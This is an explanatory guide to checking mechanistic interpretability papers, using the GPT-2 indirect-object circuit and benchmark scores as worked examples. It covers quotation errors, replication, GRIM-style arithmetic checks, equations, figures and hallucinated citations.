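# Checking interpretability research: fact-checking papers against their text and figures, and replicating their results

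## What does it mean to check an interpretability claim?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. The developers of a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, design its training process, but they don't write the procedures that the trained model follows. The model learns these during training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes recovering them as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, then test the proposal.

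A typical interpretability paper uses measurements to support a claim that certain parts of a network perform a certain function. Checking such a paper can mean comparing a quoted number with the original or rerunning the whole experiment on a different model. A claim that passes one of these checks may still fail the other.

### What the papers claim, and on what evidence

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers. The model's layers revise this list one after another. An activation is the set of numbers the model computes at one internal point for a given input, for example at layer 20 for the word "Tower". In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute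 a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary". Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

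They explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. In their account, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) make later heads attend less to the repeated name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

The evidence for a circuit comes from intervening on the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average, or its value on another input. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced a head's output with its average over sentences of the same form containing three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in the gap but removes the information about which name appeared twice.

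Ablation can also measure faithfulness, which is how closely a proposed explanation reproduces what the full model does. Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside their circuit and measured the logit difference again. It was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, a drop of 13%, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs. The clean run takes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The corrupted run takes "The Colosseum is in". The patched run takes the Colosseum prompt again, but with one component's activation overwritten by the stored one. If F is the chosen metric, the score of component k is:

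score(k) = F(patched run, component k) − F(corrupted run)

Suppose F is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and that F is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The score is then 1 − (−3) = 4. Zhang and Nanda divide this by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, here 7, which gives 0.57. A result of 1 would mean that the patch completely restored the clean behaviour. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give a real example of the same experiment in *PatchLens*, a browser tool for people with no background in the field. Copying the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt changed the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

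The direction of the copy determines what activation patching tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were necessary to maintain it. Results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted, and a patching score is very hard to interpret without knowing both the corrupted prompt and the metric. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the GPT-2 circuit with probability as the metric, they found one of the three name-mover heads and neither of the two duplicate-token heads by swapping the names. When they instead added random noise to the repeated name, they found no name-mover heads and one duplicate-token head.

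Heads and neurons are not always the right parts to study. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one response to this. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set:

activation ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …, with almost all the weights w equal to zero

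Each direction d is a feature, and researchers usually label it with a concept people recognise. If a feature's weight is high whenever the text names a city, they might call the feature "cities". Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to change what it says or does, so adding the "cities" direction should pull the model's output towards cities. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists known weak points in claims about both labels and steering. A feature can fail to respond to some instances of its concept, and steering can stop working on inputs unlike those used to develop it. The paper also recommends a null baseline, which means applying the same method where there should be nothing to find, such as in a model with random weights.

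### Six questions about one claim

Take the claim that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small recover 87% of the logit difference, and that they do so by the procedure just described. A checker can ask:

1. Do others quote it correctly?
2. Is the paper consistent with itself?
3. Does the authors' code give the reported result?
4. Does newly written code give it?
5. Does it hold on other models or data?
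6. Does the result support the interpretation?

A paper can be misquoted even when its research is sound. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to describe this circuit from memory. GPT-5 credited the work to Anthropic, though it came from Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also listed the S-inhibition heads as 7.6 and 7.9 (layer, then head), but the original paper lists 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. A human reader could just as easily misquote the original paper's 87% figure, because it appears twice with nearly opposite meanings, once for the performance the circuit keeps and once for the size of its worst failure on a different test.

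Numbers are also quoted without the measures behind them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the same task at roughly 80%, which need not contradict the 99.3%. The 99.3% comes from counting the model as correct whenever it ranks "Mary" above "John". A stricter measure, requiring "Mary" to rank above every other token in the vocabulary, would give a lower figure.

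A correct quotation can still repeat a paper's own mistake. Wang and colleagues give 26 heads in their abstract but describe only 23 in their main text. An appendix accounts for the difference by adding three heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) with less clear-cut behaviour. Without that appendix, "26" would have been an accurate quotation of a number that did not match the paper's own list. Haklay and colleagues give the circuit 18 heads, which is also compatible with 26 because they leave out eight backup heads that take over only when the main name movers are gone.

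The next thing to check is the code, which Wang and colleagues released. A paper's arithmetic can be correct even if its code gives a different answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the circuit's faithfulness rises steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages for ablation. The original work used about seven per template. If a released script used a different number by default, it would not return the paper's 87%.

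Even if the script returns 87%, someone who writes new code from the description may get a different figure without either program having a bug, because "87% of the logit difference" doesn't specify whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose that on one prompt the full model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3, which is 75%, and on another the model's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 1, which is 200%. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 89%, and averaging the two percentages gives 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues tried both and got substantially higher percentages the second way, with a few individual prompts in the tens of thousands of percent.

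A result that new code reproduces may still hold only for one model or one kind of sentence. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness was higher when the sentence names the giver first ("John and Mary … John gave") than when it names the recipient first, and that it varied widely from prompt to prompt. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the output, but some of them did not attend to the two names as the name movers do. Earlier researchers had described a similar circuit in a third model, Pythia-160M, and labelled head 2.6 a "previous-token" head. When Haklay and colleagues tested that head on 150 passages of general text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

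A second model could have "the same" circuit in several senses. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the counterpart of head 9.9 to have the same number. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five things that could match: function, position in the network, timing in training, relations to other components, and location in the space of weights. He tested timing and position on heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of Pythia model and nine seeds of each (a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run). Timing matched closely, with the heads emerging after about 1,000 training steps in every size, while position varied much more. Researchers extending a claim to a new model therefore have to state in advance which kind of match would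 count as success.

This claim is weakest in its interpretation, though Wang and colleagues did more than most to test it. They searched for sets of circuit heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and for some sets the gap was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the full model evidently has resources for the task that the circuit lacks. They also left every MLP running, and the model cannot do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer switched off, so the 26 heads are at best the attention part of an explanation. Finally, they defined the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues cut the unlisted connections instead, the median faithfulness was well over 100%, which means that the circuit typically separated the two names more sharply than the full model did.

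Other evidence supports the explanation. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The general claim that the model detects duplicates seems decently supported, more so than the exact list of heads and connections. A result can also be an artefact of the method even when every number is correct.

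### Rerun, reimplementation, extension

Questions 3 to 5 involve repeating an experiment, and the terms for that are inconsistent. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science*, a 2019 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, and "replicability" for getting consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. Other fields have used the words the other way round, as did the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computer science, until it swapped its two definitions in 2020. Neither of the Academies' terms fits well when researchers run new code on the original data, which is common in machine learning.

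A rerun repeats an experiment with the authors' code and data. A reimplementation repeats it with new code that follows the paper's description. An extension applies the experiment's design to a different model, dataset or set of concepts. Any of these counts as a replication if people other than the authors carry it out.

The three kinds of replication catch different faults. A rerun repeats any bugs in the original program, so a matching result mainly shows that the paper reported the program's output accurately. Someone who writes the code from scratch has to make a decision wherever the paper's description is vague, which is how Miller and colleagues came upon the order of averaging. A failed extension is harder to interpret, because the original claim may be wrong or the new model may work differently.

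### What a checker has to work with

The text of a paper shows what its authors claimed, which settles disputes about quotation, but it rarely contains every setting. Figures can show differences that an average hides. Wang and colleagues plot each set of removed heads as its own point, so a reader can see that the worst failures came from a deliberate search and that random removals did little damage. Appendices often contain the details needed to check whether a paper is consistent, such as the three missing heads, or to reimplement its experiments, such as the 15 sentence templates. The code records choices that the paper leaves out, but reading it cannot prove that this version produced the published numbers.

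Papers also change between versions. Wang and colleagues posted their paper in November 2022 and published it at a conference in 2023, and later authors cite it under either year. Comparing versions can show when a number or qualification was added or removed. Before calling something a misquotation, a checker needs to know which version the citing author read.

None of this replaces access to the model. Ablation, patching and steering all require reading and overwriting activations, so somebody must hold the weights, the learned numbers that make up the network. Anyone can download GPT-2's weights. Larger models can be accessible too. Lincroft and colleagues run their tool on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that hosts open-weight models and lets outsiders intervene on them remotely.

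When a company keeps a model's weights closed and gives outsiders only text replies, outsiders can still check quotations and internal consistency. They can read any code the company releases, but they can't run the part that needs the model's activations, or run their own reimplementation on the model. They can give the public product the same prompts, but this doesn't show how the model produces its replies. Their remaining option is to test whether the result extends to an open model. If the effect doesn't appear there, the company's claim about its own model may still be true, and outsiders can't find out whether it is.

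## How do you check a number, an equation or a figure against the paper?

Checking a claim against the paper behind it takes only the paper, a calculator and sometimes the code. Peer-reviewed papers still need this check. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. Of the mistakes it flagged, 54.0% were in formulas, derivations or proofs and 9.3% were in tables or figures. People reviewed 316 of the flags and confirmed 263, so about one in six was a false alarm. Most of the mistakes were minor.

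### Numbers

Checking a number means finding it in the source and recording its unit, denominator, model, test conditions and metric, along with the version of the paper. A claim can have the right digits and still get one of these details wrong. The paper can also be wrong. Bianchi and colleagues describe a published paper that gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the dataset had about 0.3 million. A correct quotation would have repeated the error, and only a comparison with the dataset would have revealed it.

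Authors often state one result several times, in the abstract, the text, a table and a figure, so checking it involves comparing all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives the model's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 as 98% in the opening text and 97.6% in a table. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The two scores agree, since 97.6 rounds to 98.

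Rounding can't explain every difference. Engadget's article *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model in the world'* reported that Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems, and 57.7% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. OpenAI's page lists 99.9% and 57.9%. Engadget may have miscopied the figures, or OpenAI may have revised its page after the launch. An archived copy of the page from launch day could show which happened, so it's useful to record the date you read a web page as well as its address.

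A benchmark can also change while keeping the same name. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a fault in its grading program and re-graded models' existing answers. If one writer quoted a model's score before the re-grading and another quoted it afterward, their numbers could differ without either having made a mistake.

The next check is whether the number is a typical result or the best of several. OpenAI notes that its table shows the highest score a model reached at any effort setting, which controls how much computing the model spends on an answer. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, OpenAI gives two figures for Astra, 88.0% in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. A news story that reported only the 99.2%, without saying "within four attempts", would overstate how well Astra does on the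 first try.

The same thing happens with repeated runs. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which compares several models on the original problem set, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs. They weren't the same six each time, so it solved eight (17%) across both runs. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI had now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, but explained that this total combines attempts by different models at different times and that Astra itself had not scored 100%.

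The next step is to recompute whatever you can. Percentages need particular care because the difference between two of them can be described in several ways. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports 65.7% for its previous model and 72.6% for Astra. That is a rise of 6.9 percentage points. It is also a 10.5% increase (6.9 / 65.7), and it closes 20% of the gap between the old score and 100%. All three are correct, but it would be wrong to call the rise 10.5 percentage points.

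When the inputs are themselves rounded, work out the range of answers they allow before calling anything a mismatch. Bianchi and colleagues report an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across all 2,500 papers. They also give averages for each venue: 4.49 for 1,600 papers, 4.68 for 500 and 5.28 for 400. Combining these gives:

(1,600 × 4.49 + 500 × 4.68 + 400 × 5.28) ÷ 2,500 = 4.654

That rounds to 4.65. But each venue's average could be off by up to 0.005, so the true combined value lies between about 4.649 and 4.659. Values in that range from 4.655 up round to 4.66, so the figures are compatible.

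Rounding also limits how precise a percentage can be. Bianchi and colleagues describe the rise from 3.8 mistakes per paper to 5.9 as 55.3%, which is what the rounded figures give. But 3.8 could be anything from 3.75 to 3.85, and 5.9 anything from 5.85 to 5.95, so the rise could be as small as 52% or as large as 59%, and "about 55%" is safer to quote.

### The GRIM test

Even without seeing any data, a reader can show that some reported numbers are impossible. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, introduced a method for this in psychology, called GRIM for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, their total is a whole number and their average must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 can't be right.

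The test also works for percentages, as scrutiny's *GRIM*, the guide to a free software package that runs it, explains. If a model attempts n problems and gets each one right or wrong, then:

reported percentage = 100 × k/n, after rounding, for some whole number k

To check whether a reported percentage is possible for a sample of n items, multiply it by n, take the whole numbers on either side, divide each by n and round to the precision reported. For example, FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems, so a score of 97.6% would mean 41.97 correct answers. But 42/43 rounds to 97.7% and 41/43 to 95.3%, so no whole number of correct answers gives 97.6%.

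Several innocent explanations could account for this:

- **Truncation.** Somebody may have cut 97.67 to 97.6 instead of rounding it.
- **An excluded problem.** If OpenAI scored the model on 42 problems, 41/42 is 97.62%, which rounds correctly.
- **Averaging over runs.** An average doesn't have to correspond to a whole number of problems. With 43 problems, though, an average of 97.6% would need at least 19 runs.

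A better answer is probably 40/41, which is 97.56% and also rounds to 97.6%. According to the benchmark's own page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), two of the 43 problems are public, and the scores shown there come from the 41 private ones unless it states otherwise. Epoch did the same with the original set of 50, scoring models on 48.

Astra's score alone isn't enough to tell whether there were 41 problems or 42, but the other scores in OpenAI's table are. That table lists 87.8% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. 量子位 instead gives 90.2% for Claude Fable 5. The table below shows the closest possible score for each number of problems, with matches in bold.

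| Reported score | Out of 41 | Out of 42 | Out of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | **40 = 97.6%** | **41 = 97.6%** | 42 = 97.7% |
| 90.2% | **37 = 90.2%** | 38 = 90.5% | 39 = 90.7% |
| 87.8% | **36 = 87.8%** | 37 = 88.1% | 38 = 88.4% |
| 83.0% | 34 = 82.9% | 35 = 83.3% | 36 = 83.7% |
| 73.2% | **30 = 73.2%** | 31 = 73.8% | 31 = 72.1% |

Of the three possible totals, only 41 problems fits nearly all the reported scores. No score out of 43 gives 87.8% or 73.2%, even if the percentages were truncated instead of rounded. With 41 problems, the two figures for Claude Fable 5 are one problem apart, which a second run could easily explain. The 83.0% fits none of the three totals. Perhaps someone rounded 82.93% (34 out of 41) to 83% and someone else later added the decimal place.

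The answer is still an inference, because Epoch describes only how it reports its own scores. OpenAI ran its own evaluation, and its table doesn't give the number of problems. The two organisations have used different sets of problems before, and Epoch listed this as one possible reason why OpenAI's FrontierMath results differed from its own. A careful checker would write "probably 40 of 41" and would have no grounds for calling the 97.6% an error.

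Mismatches often turn out to be errors, at least in psychology. Brown and Heathers were able to test 71 articles from leading journals and found at least one impossible average in about half of them. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received it for nine, all of which contained at least one reporting error. Authors who share their data may not be typical, but the result justifies asking. A paper's authors can usually settle whether a mismatch is an error by saying in one sentence what they counted.

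The test has little power when n is large. With 43 problems, only 44 of the 1,001 percentages from 0.0 to 100.0 are possible, so a mistyped score will usually fail. With 1,000 problems or more, every percentage with one decimal place is possible and the test can't detect anything. Coarse rounding also weakens the test. OpenAI's "98%" is compatible with a total of 41, 42 or 43 problems, and the question came up because the table gives an extra decimal.

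A correct percentage can look wrong if it was rounded from an exact half. Six problems out of 48 is 12.5%, which Epoch reported as 13%. Some software rounds halves to the nearest even number, which would give 12%, so a checker should accept either.

You can reverse the arithmetic to recover the count behind a percentage. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that Astra scored 3% on 68 open mathematical problems, which must be two problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the 28 Tier 4 problems to which OpenAI had access and 55% on the 20 that Epoch held back. These are 7 and 11 problems, or 18 of 48 in total, and the resulting 37.5% matches the 38% that Epoch reports overall. Because the counts are small, the gap of 30 percentage points deserves some caution, and Epoch found that it was not statistically significant.

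### Equations

To check an equation, you can first write down what each symbol means, including how the quantity changes when things get better or worse. You can then test the equation on cases where you already know the answer.

Lan and colleagues include a condition for deciding whether a circuit is minimal, meaning that it contains no unnecessary parts. M is the full model, C is the circuit, k is any component of the circuit, and F compares the circuit's behaviour with the model's on some dataset. The condition is:

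F(M, C without k) > F(M, C), for every k in C

The inequality means that removing any component must increase F. This is correct if F measures discrepancy, which is zero when the circuit behaves exactly like the model and grows as they diverge, because removing a necessary component should increase it. If F instead measures faithfulness, which is high when the two agree, removing a necessary component should lower it, so the inequality should be reversed.

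For example, in the GPT-2 circuit from the previous section, the full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 3.10. Suppose removing one head lowers the circuit's logit difference to 2.50.

| Meaning of F | Whole circuit | Without the head | Does F increase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy (gap in logit difference) | 0.46 | 1.06 | Yes |
| Faithfulness (share of the model's logit difference) | 87% | 70% | No |

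The head obviously contributes, but under the second meaning the condition would class it as unnecessary.

Lan and colleagues define F only as a metric for comparing the two behaviours, which leaves open whether a higher value means a closer match or a larger discrepancy. Just before this, they use F for a metric in activation patching, such as the logit difference, where a higher value means better performance. A reader who carried that meaning over would get the condition backwards. The condition is ambiguous and needs the words "where F is a discrepancy".

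Limiting cases also help check the condition. If a component does nothing, removing it leaves F unchanged, so the strict sign ">" correctly rejects it, while "≥" would let it through. If two components can each substitute for the other, removing either one alone may change nothing, and the condition would then reject both, even though removing both together would break the circuit. This matters for the GPT-2 circuit, which has backup heads. Wang and colleagues designed their minimality test to handle such cases. They could remove other heads first, then measure the absolute size of the change from removing the head in question. Using the absolute size also avoids the problem of direction.

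In a third case, where a circuit's faithfulness is above 100%, reversing the sign may not be enough. If removing a component lowers faithfulness from 130% to 105%, the drop would make the component look necessary. But the circuit now behaves more like the model, so the discrepancy has fallen too.

The same kind of test can resolve unclear notation. Lan and colleagues describe activation patching as running the model on the corrupted prompt "with clean → corrupted" at component k. The arrow could mean that the clean activation goes into the corrupted run, or that the corrupted activation replaces the clean one. Only the first reading describes a meaningful experiment, because the second would replace the corrupted activation with itself, so nothing would change and every component would score zero.

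Checking units catches other mistakes. An equation can't add a logit to a probability, and both sides must have the same units. In the previous section, the patching score of 4 is in logits, while Zhang and Nanda's divided version, 0.57, is a fraction with no units. Both describe the same experiment, so the entries in a table that mixed the two kinds of score couldn't be compared.

The next step is to read the code, if the authors have released it, to see whether they ran the equation they printed. For the minimality condition, it would be enough to pass the full model to the function as if it were the circuit. A discrepancy function will return 0, and a faithfulness function will usually return 1 or 100%. It also helps to check whether the code averages before or after dividing.

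An apparent error in an equation may come from the software that converted the PDF to text, so it's worth checking the PDF before reporting it. Conversion can lose a minus sign, flatten an exponent or turn one symbol into another, and a reader who sees only the converted text can't tell. Bianchi and colleagues restricted their study to venues with single-column papers partly because conversion produces fewer errors on that layout. One machine-converted copy of Lan and colleagues' paper scrambles a table on the page after the minimality condition, leaving fragments such as "nd tions" in the cells, and a similar error could reverse an inequality.

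### Figures

A figure's caption should state what each point represents and which cases are left out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* plots how many actions Astra needed on each level of the test, compared with a human baseline. Each dot is a level that Astra completed, so failed levels don't appear. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who put the share of levels on which Astra beat the baseline at 96%. A checker should ask whether that is a share of all levels or only of completed ones. The two shares are almost the same if a model completes nearly every level, but if it completes only half, 96% of the completed levels is 48% of the total.

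If a bar chart's axis starts at 80% instead of zero, the bar for a score of 97.6% is almost six times as tall as the bar for 83.0%, although the score is only 1.18 times as high. A shortened axis is reasonable when small differences matter, but the reader has to take the values from the labels and ignore the heights. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A gap that looks small near the top can therefore be larger in absolute terms than everything below it. It also helps to check whether side-by-side panels use the same scale.

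Error bars may show the standard deviation, which describes how much individual results vary, or the standard error, which describes how uncertain the average is. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results, so it shrinks as the sample grows. Bianchi and colleagues state that their bars are standard errors. For all 2,500 papers, the standard error is 0.04 mistakes per paper. Multiplying by the square root of 2,500, which is 50, gives a standard deviation of about 2 mistakes. A reader who mistook the standard error for the standard deviation would think that almost every paper contains between 4.5 and 4.8 mistakes, when the number varies widely. Other papers plot a 95% confidence interval, which usually extends about two standard errors on each side of the average.

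The meaning of error bars also depends on what the authors varied. An interpretability paper may average over 1,000 prompts on one trained model and show very short error bars. These describe uncertainty about the prompts, not whether the same circuit would appear if someone trained the model again from a different seed. Testing that requires several trained models, which Trott had. It helps to record the number of seeds separately from the number of prompts, and to check whether the plotted line is the average seed or the best one.

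Many interpretability figures show examples, such as passages of text on which a feature is active. If these are the passages with the highest activations, the figure shows the feature at its most convincing, and passages with weaker activations may look different. Lan and colleagues advise testing on random or complete samples and reporting the cases that fail. The caption or appendix should state how the examples were chosen. If neither does, it is safer to treat the figure as an illustration of the claim and look elsewhere for the evidence.

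Sometimes a value appears only as a point on a plot. To read it, find the pixel positions of two labelled marks on the axis, then the position of the point. On an ordinary scale:

value = a + (b − a) × (distance from mark a to the point) ÷ (distance from mark a to mark b)

If the 0 and 1 marks on the y-axis are 300 pixels apart and a point is 261 pixels above the 0, its value is 261/300, or 0.87. If you can place the point to within 2 pixels, the reading error is 2/300, or about 0.007. Rounding that up to 0.01 allows for error in placing the two marks, so the reading is 0.87 ± 0.01. This would confirm a claim of 87% and contradict one of 90%, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 86.5% from 87.5%.

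On a logarithmic scale, the same calculation applies to the logarithms of the values, and the error becomes a percentage. If each factor of 10 takes up 100 pixels, an error of 2 pixels changes the value by about 5%, which is 0.05 at a value of 1 and 50 at a value of 1,000. Reading the point several times, or having a second person read it, shows how much the measurement varies. If the PDF stores the plot as lines and shapes, zooming in helps, and software can often extract the exact coordinates with only a tiny remaining error. The value should be marked as read from a figure so that nobody later quotes it as a number the authors reported.

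### A record for each claim

A short record lets a second person repeat the check without starting again. It should separate what the checker found from what they concluded, and name the evidence that would settle an open question. The records for the two main examples follow.

| Field | Benchmark score | Minimality condition |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | F(M, C without k) > F(M, C) for every k in C |
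| Source and place | OpenAI, table of academic benchmarks | Lan and colleagues, technical background |
| Version | Benchmark version 2; date of reading | Paper version; PDF or converted text |
| Quantity and unit | Share of problems solved, in per cent | F, a comparison of circuit and model |
| Denominator or data | Number of problems not given | Any dataset D |
| Conditions | OpenAI's own run; best score at any effort | Remove one component at a time |
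| Check | 42/43 = 97.7%; 41/42 and 40/41 = 97.6% | Correct for a discrepancy, reversed for faithfulness |
| Likely explanation | Two public problems left out | F is a discrepancy |
| Status | Probably 40 of 41 | Ambiguous |
| What would settle it | The number of problems OpenAI used | A definition of F, or the code |

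## How do you check a citation, and how often are citations wrong?

A citation can be wrong because the cited work doesn't exist, because the reference gets the work's details wrong, or because the work doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Searching a few databases will usually expose an invented work or a wrong author. Checking whether a real work supports the claim requires reading the relevant passage.

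*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 100 hallucinated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Hallucinated citations refer to works that don't exist, at least as described, and usually come from language models. Sixty-six were entirely invented, 27 mixed real details with false ones, four had a working identifier that opened a different paper, and two contained unfilled placeholders, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname".

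The last of the 100 was listed as a 2023 work by "Nanda, N." titled "Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2". No work with this title exists, but Neel Nanda is a real interpretability researcher who wrote on similar subjects that year, so someone who knows the field could easily miss the error.

Ansari also reports that all 100 citations combined more than one kind of error, but this may result from the coding procedure, which gave every citation both a primary and a secondary category.

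### Does the work exist, and are its details right?

Four steps settle most cases:

1. **Follow the identifier.** This is usually a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for a document, or a preprint number. Compare the title and authors on the page that opens with those in the reference. One of Ansari's examples names a paper on "few-shot learning" by five authors, and its identifier opens a real paper with a different title and different authors. A reader who only checked that the link worked would have accepted it.
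2. **Search for the exact title.** Try more than one database, then the journal's or conference's own contents list.
3. **Compare the whole author list.** The developers of *Hallucination Detector* (2026), an automated checker, found that authorship was the decisive field. Ansari describes a reference to a real paper on MuSR, a test of reasoning, that left out two of its authors and added a third person.
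4. **Compare the year, venue and version.** Differences here are often innocent, as with the two possible years for Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 paper. The MuSR reference named the wrong conference as well as the wrong authors, which is harder to excuse.

A failed search doesn't prove that a cited work is invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes an automated check of 5,514 citations in surveys of AI research, which flagged 939 (17%). Of the flagged citations, 78.5% were parsing failures, in which software had garbled the reference while extracting it from the paper, and 16.4% had a DOI that didn't resolve. Only 5.1% of the flagged citations, about 48 or 0.9% of all those checked, resembled nothing in the databases. Reporting every flag as a hallucination would therefore have overstated the problem almost twentyfold.

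A search can also return a work that doesn't exist. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, marking these entries "[citation]", so an invented work can get an entry. Ansari found one false reference, to a paper called "Neuralrgb-d", that had already appeared in an early version of another paper, where it was later corrected. Ansari suspects that a language model learned the error from its training data, although an author could also have copied it from the earlier reference list. A second paper that cites the same work is therefore weak evidence that the work exists, and the checker needs to find the work itself.

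### Does the work support the sentence?

To check a citation, a reader first finds the passage it relies on. Searching for a number or a distinctive term is quicker than reading from the start, but the reader also needs the surrounding paragraphs, since a qualification may come a sentence later. The reader then compares the citing claim with the passage in scope (which models, data and conditions each covers) and strength (how large or certain a result each describes).

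Suppose an author cites Wang and colleagues for this sentence: "Language models identify indirect objects with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which fully explains the behaviour." The cited paper exists, and the bibliographic details and the number of heads are correct.

| | The citing sentence | The cited paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "Language models" | GPT-2 small |
| Inputs | Indirect objects in general | Sentences built from 15 templates |
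| Strength | "Fully explains" | Keeps 87% of the logit difference |
| Parts of the model | Attention heads only | Attention heads, with every MLP left running |

The paper supports only a narrower and weaker version of this sentence. A fair checker would mark the sentence "partly supported" and give the wording that the paper does support.

If the cited work took the claim from another source, checking it means following the citations back to the people who did the measurement. For example, an author who took the circuit's size from Haklay and colleagues would repeat their count of 18, which omits the backup heads. A reader would have to go back to Wang and colleagues to find all 26. Tracing citations also prevents double counting, because five papers that repeat one measurement are still one piece of evidence.

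### How often do papers cite works that don't exist?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest audit so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 to 2025. Three of their four sources are preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). The fourth is PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, from which they drew a random 10%.

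*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* explains that the researchers skipped references without a title, 18.2% of the total, so they tested at most about 91 million. They looked up each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1%. For the rest, they used a language model to remove references to non-academic material, such as news articles, and to repair garbled titles. They then searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% that were still unmatched.

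Some references failed to match even before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because of formatting faults or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues treated that month's rate as the background and counted only the rise above it. For each month:

hallucinated references = all references × (unmatched rate − unmatched rate in November 2022)

They estimated the difference in brackets with a regression that adjusts for which journals and conferences the papers cited, since some are harder to match than others. For August 2025 it gave these results:

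| Source | Rise since November 2022 (percentage points) | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21 | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27 | 8,140 |

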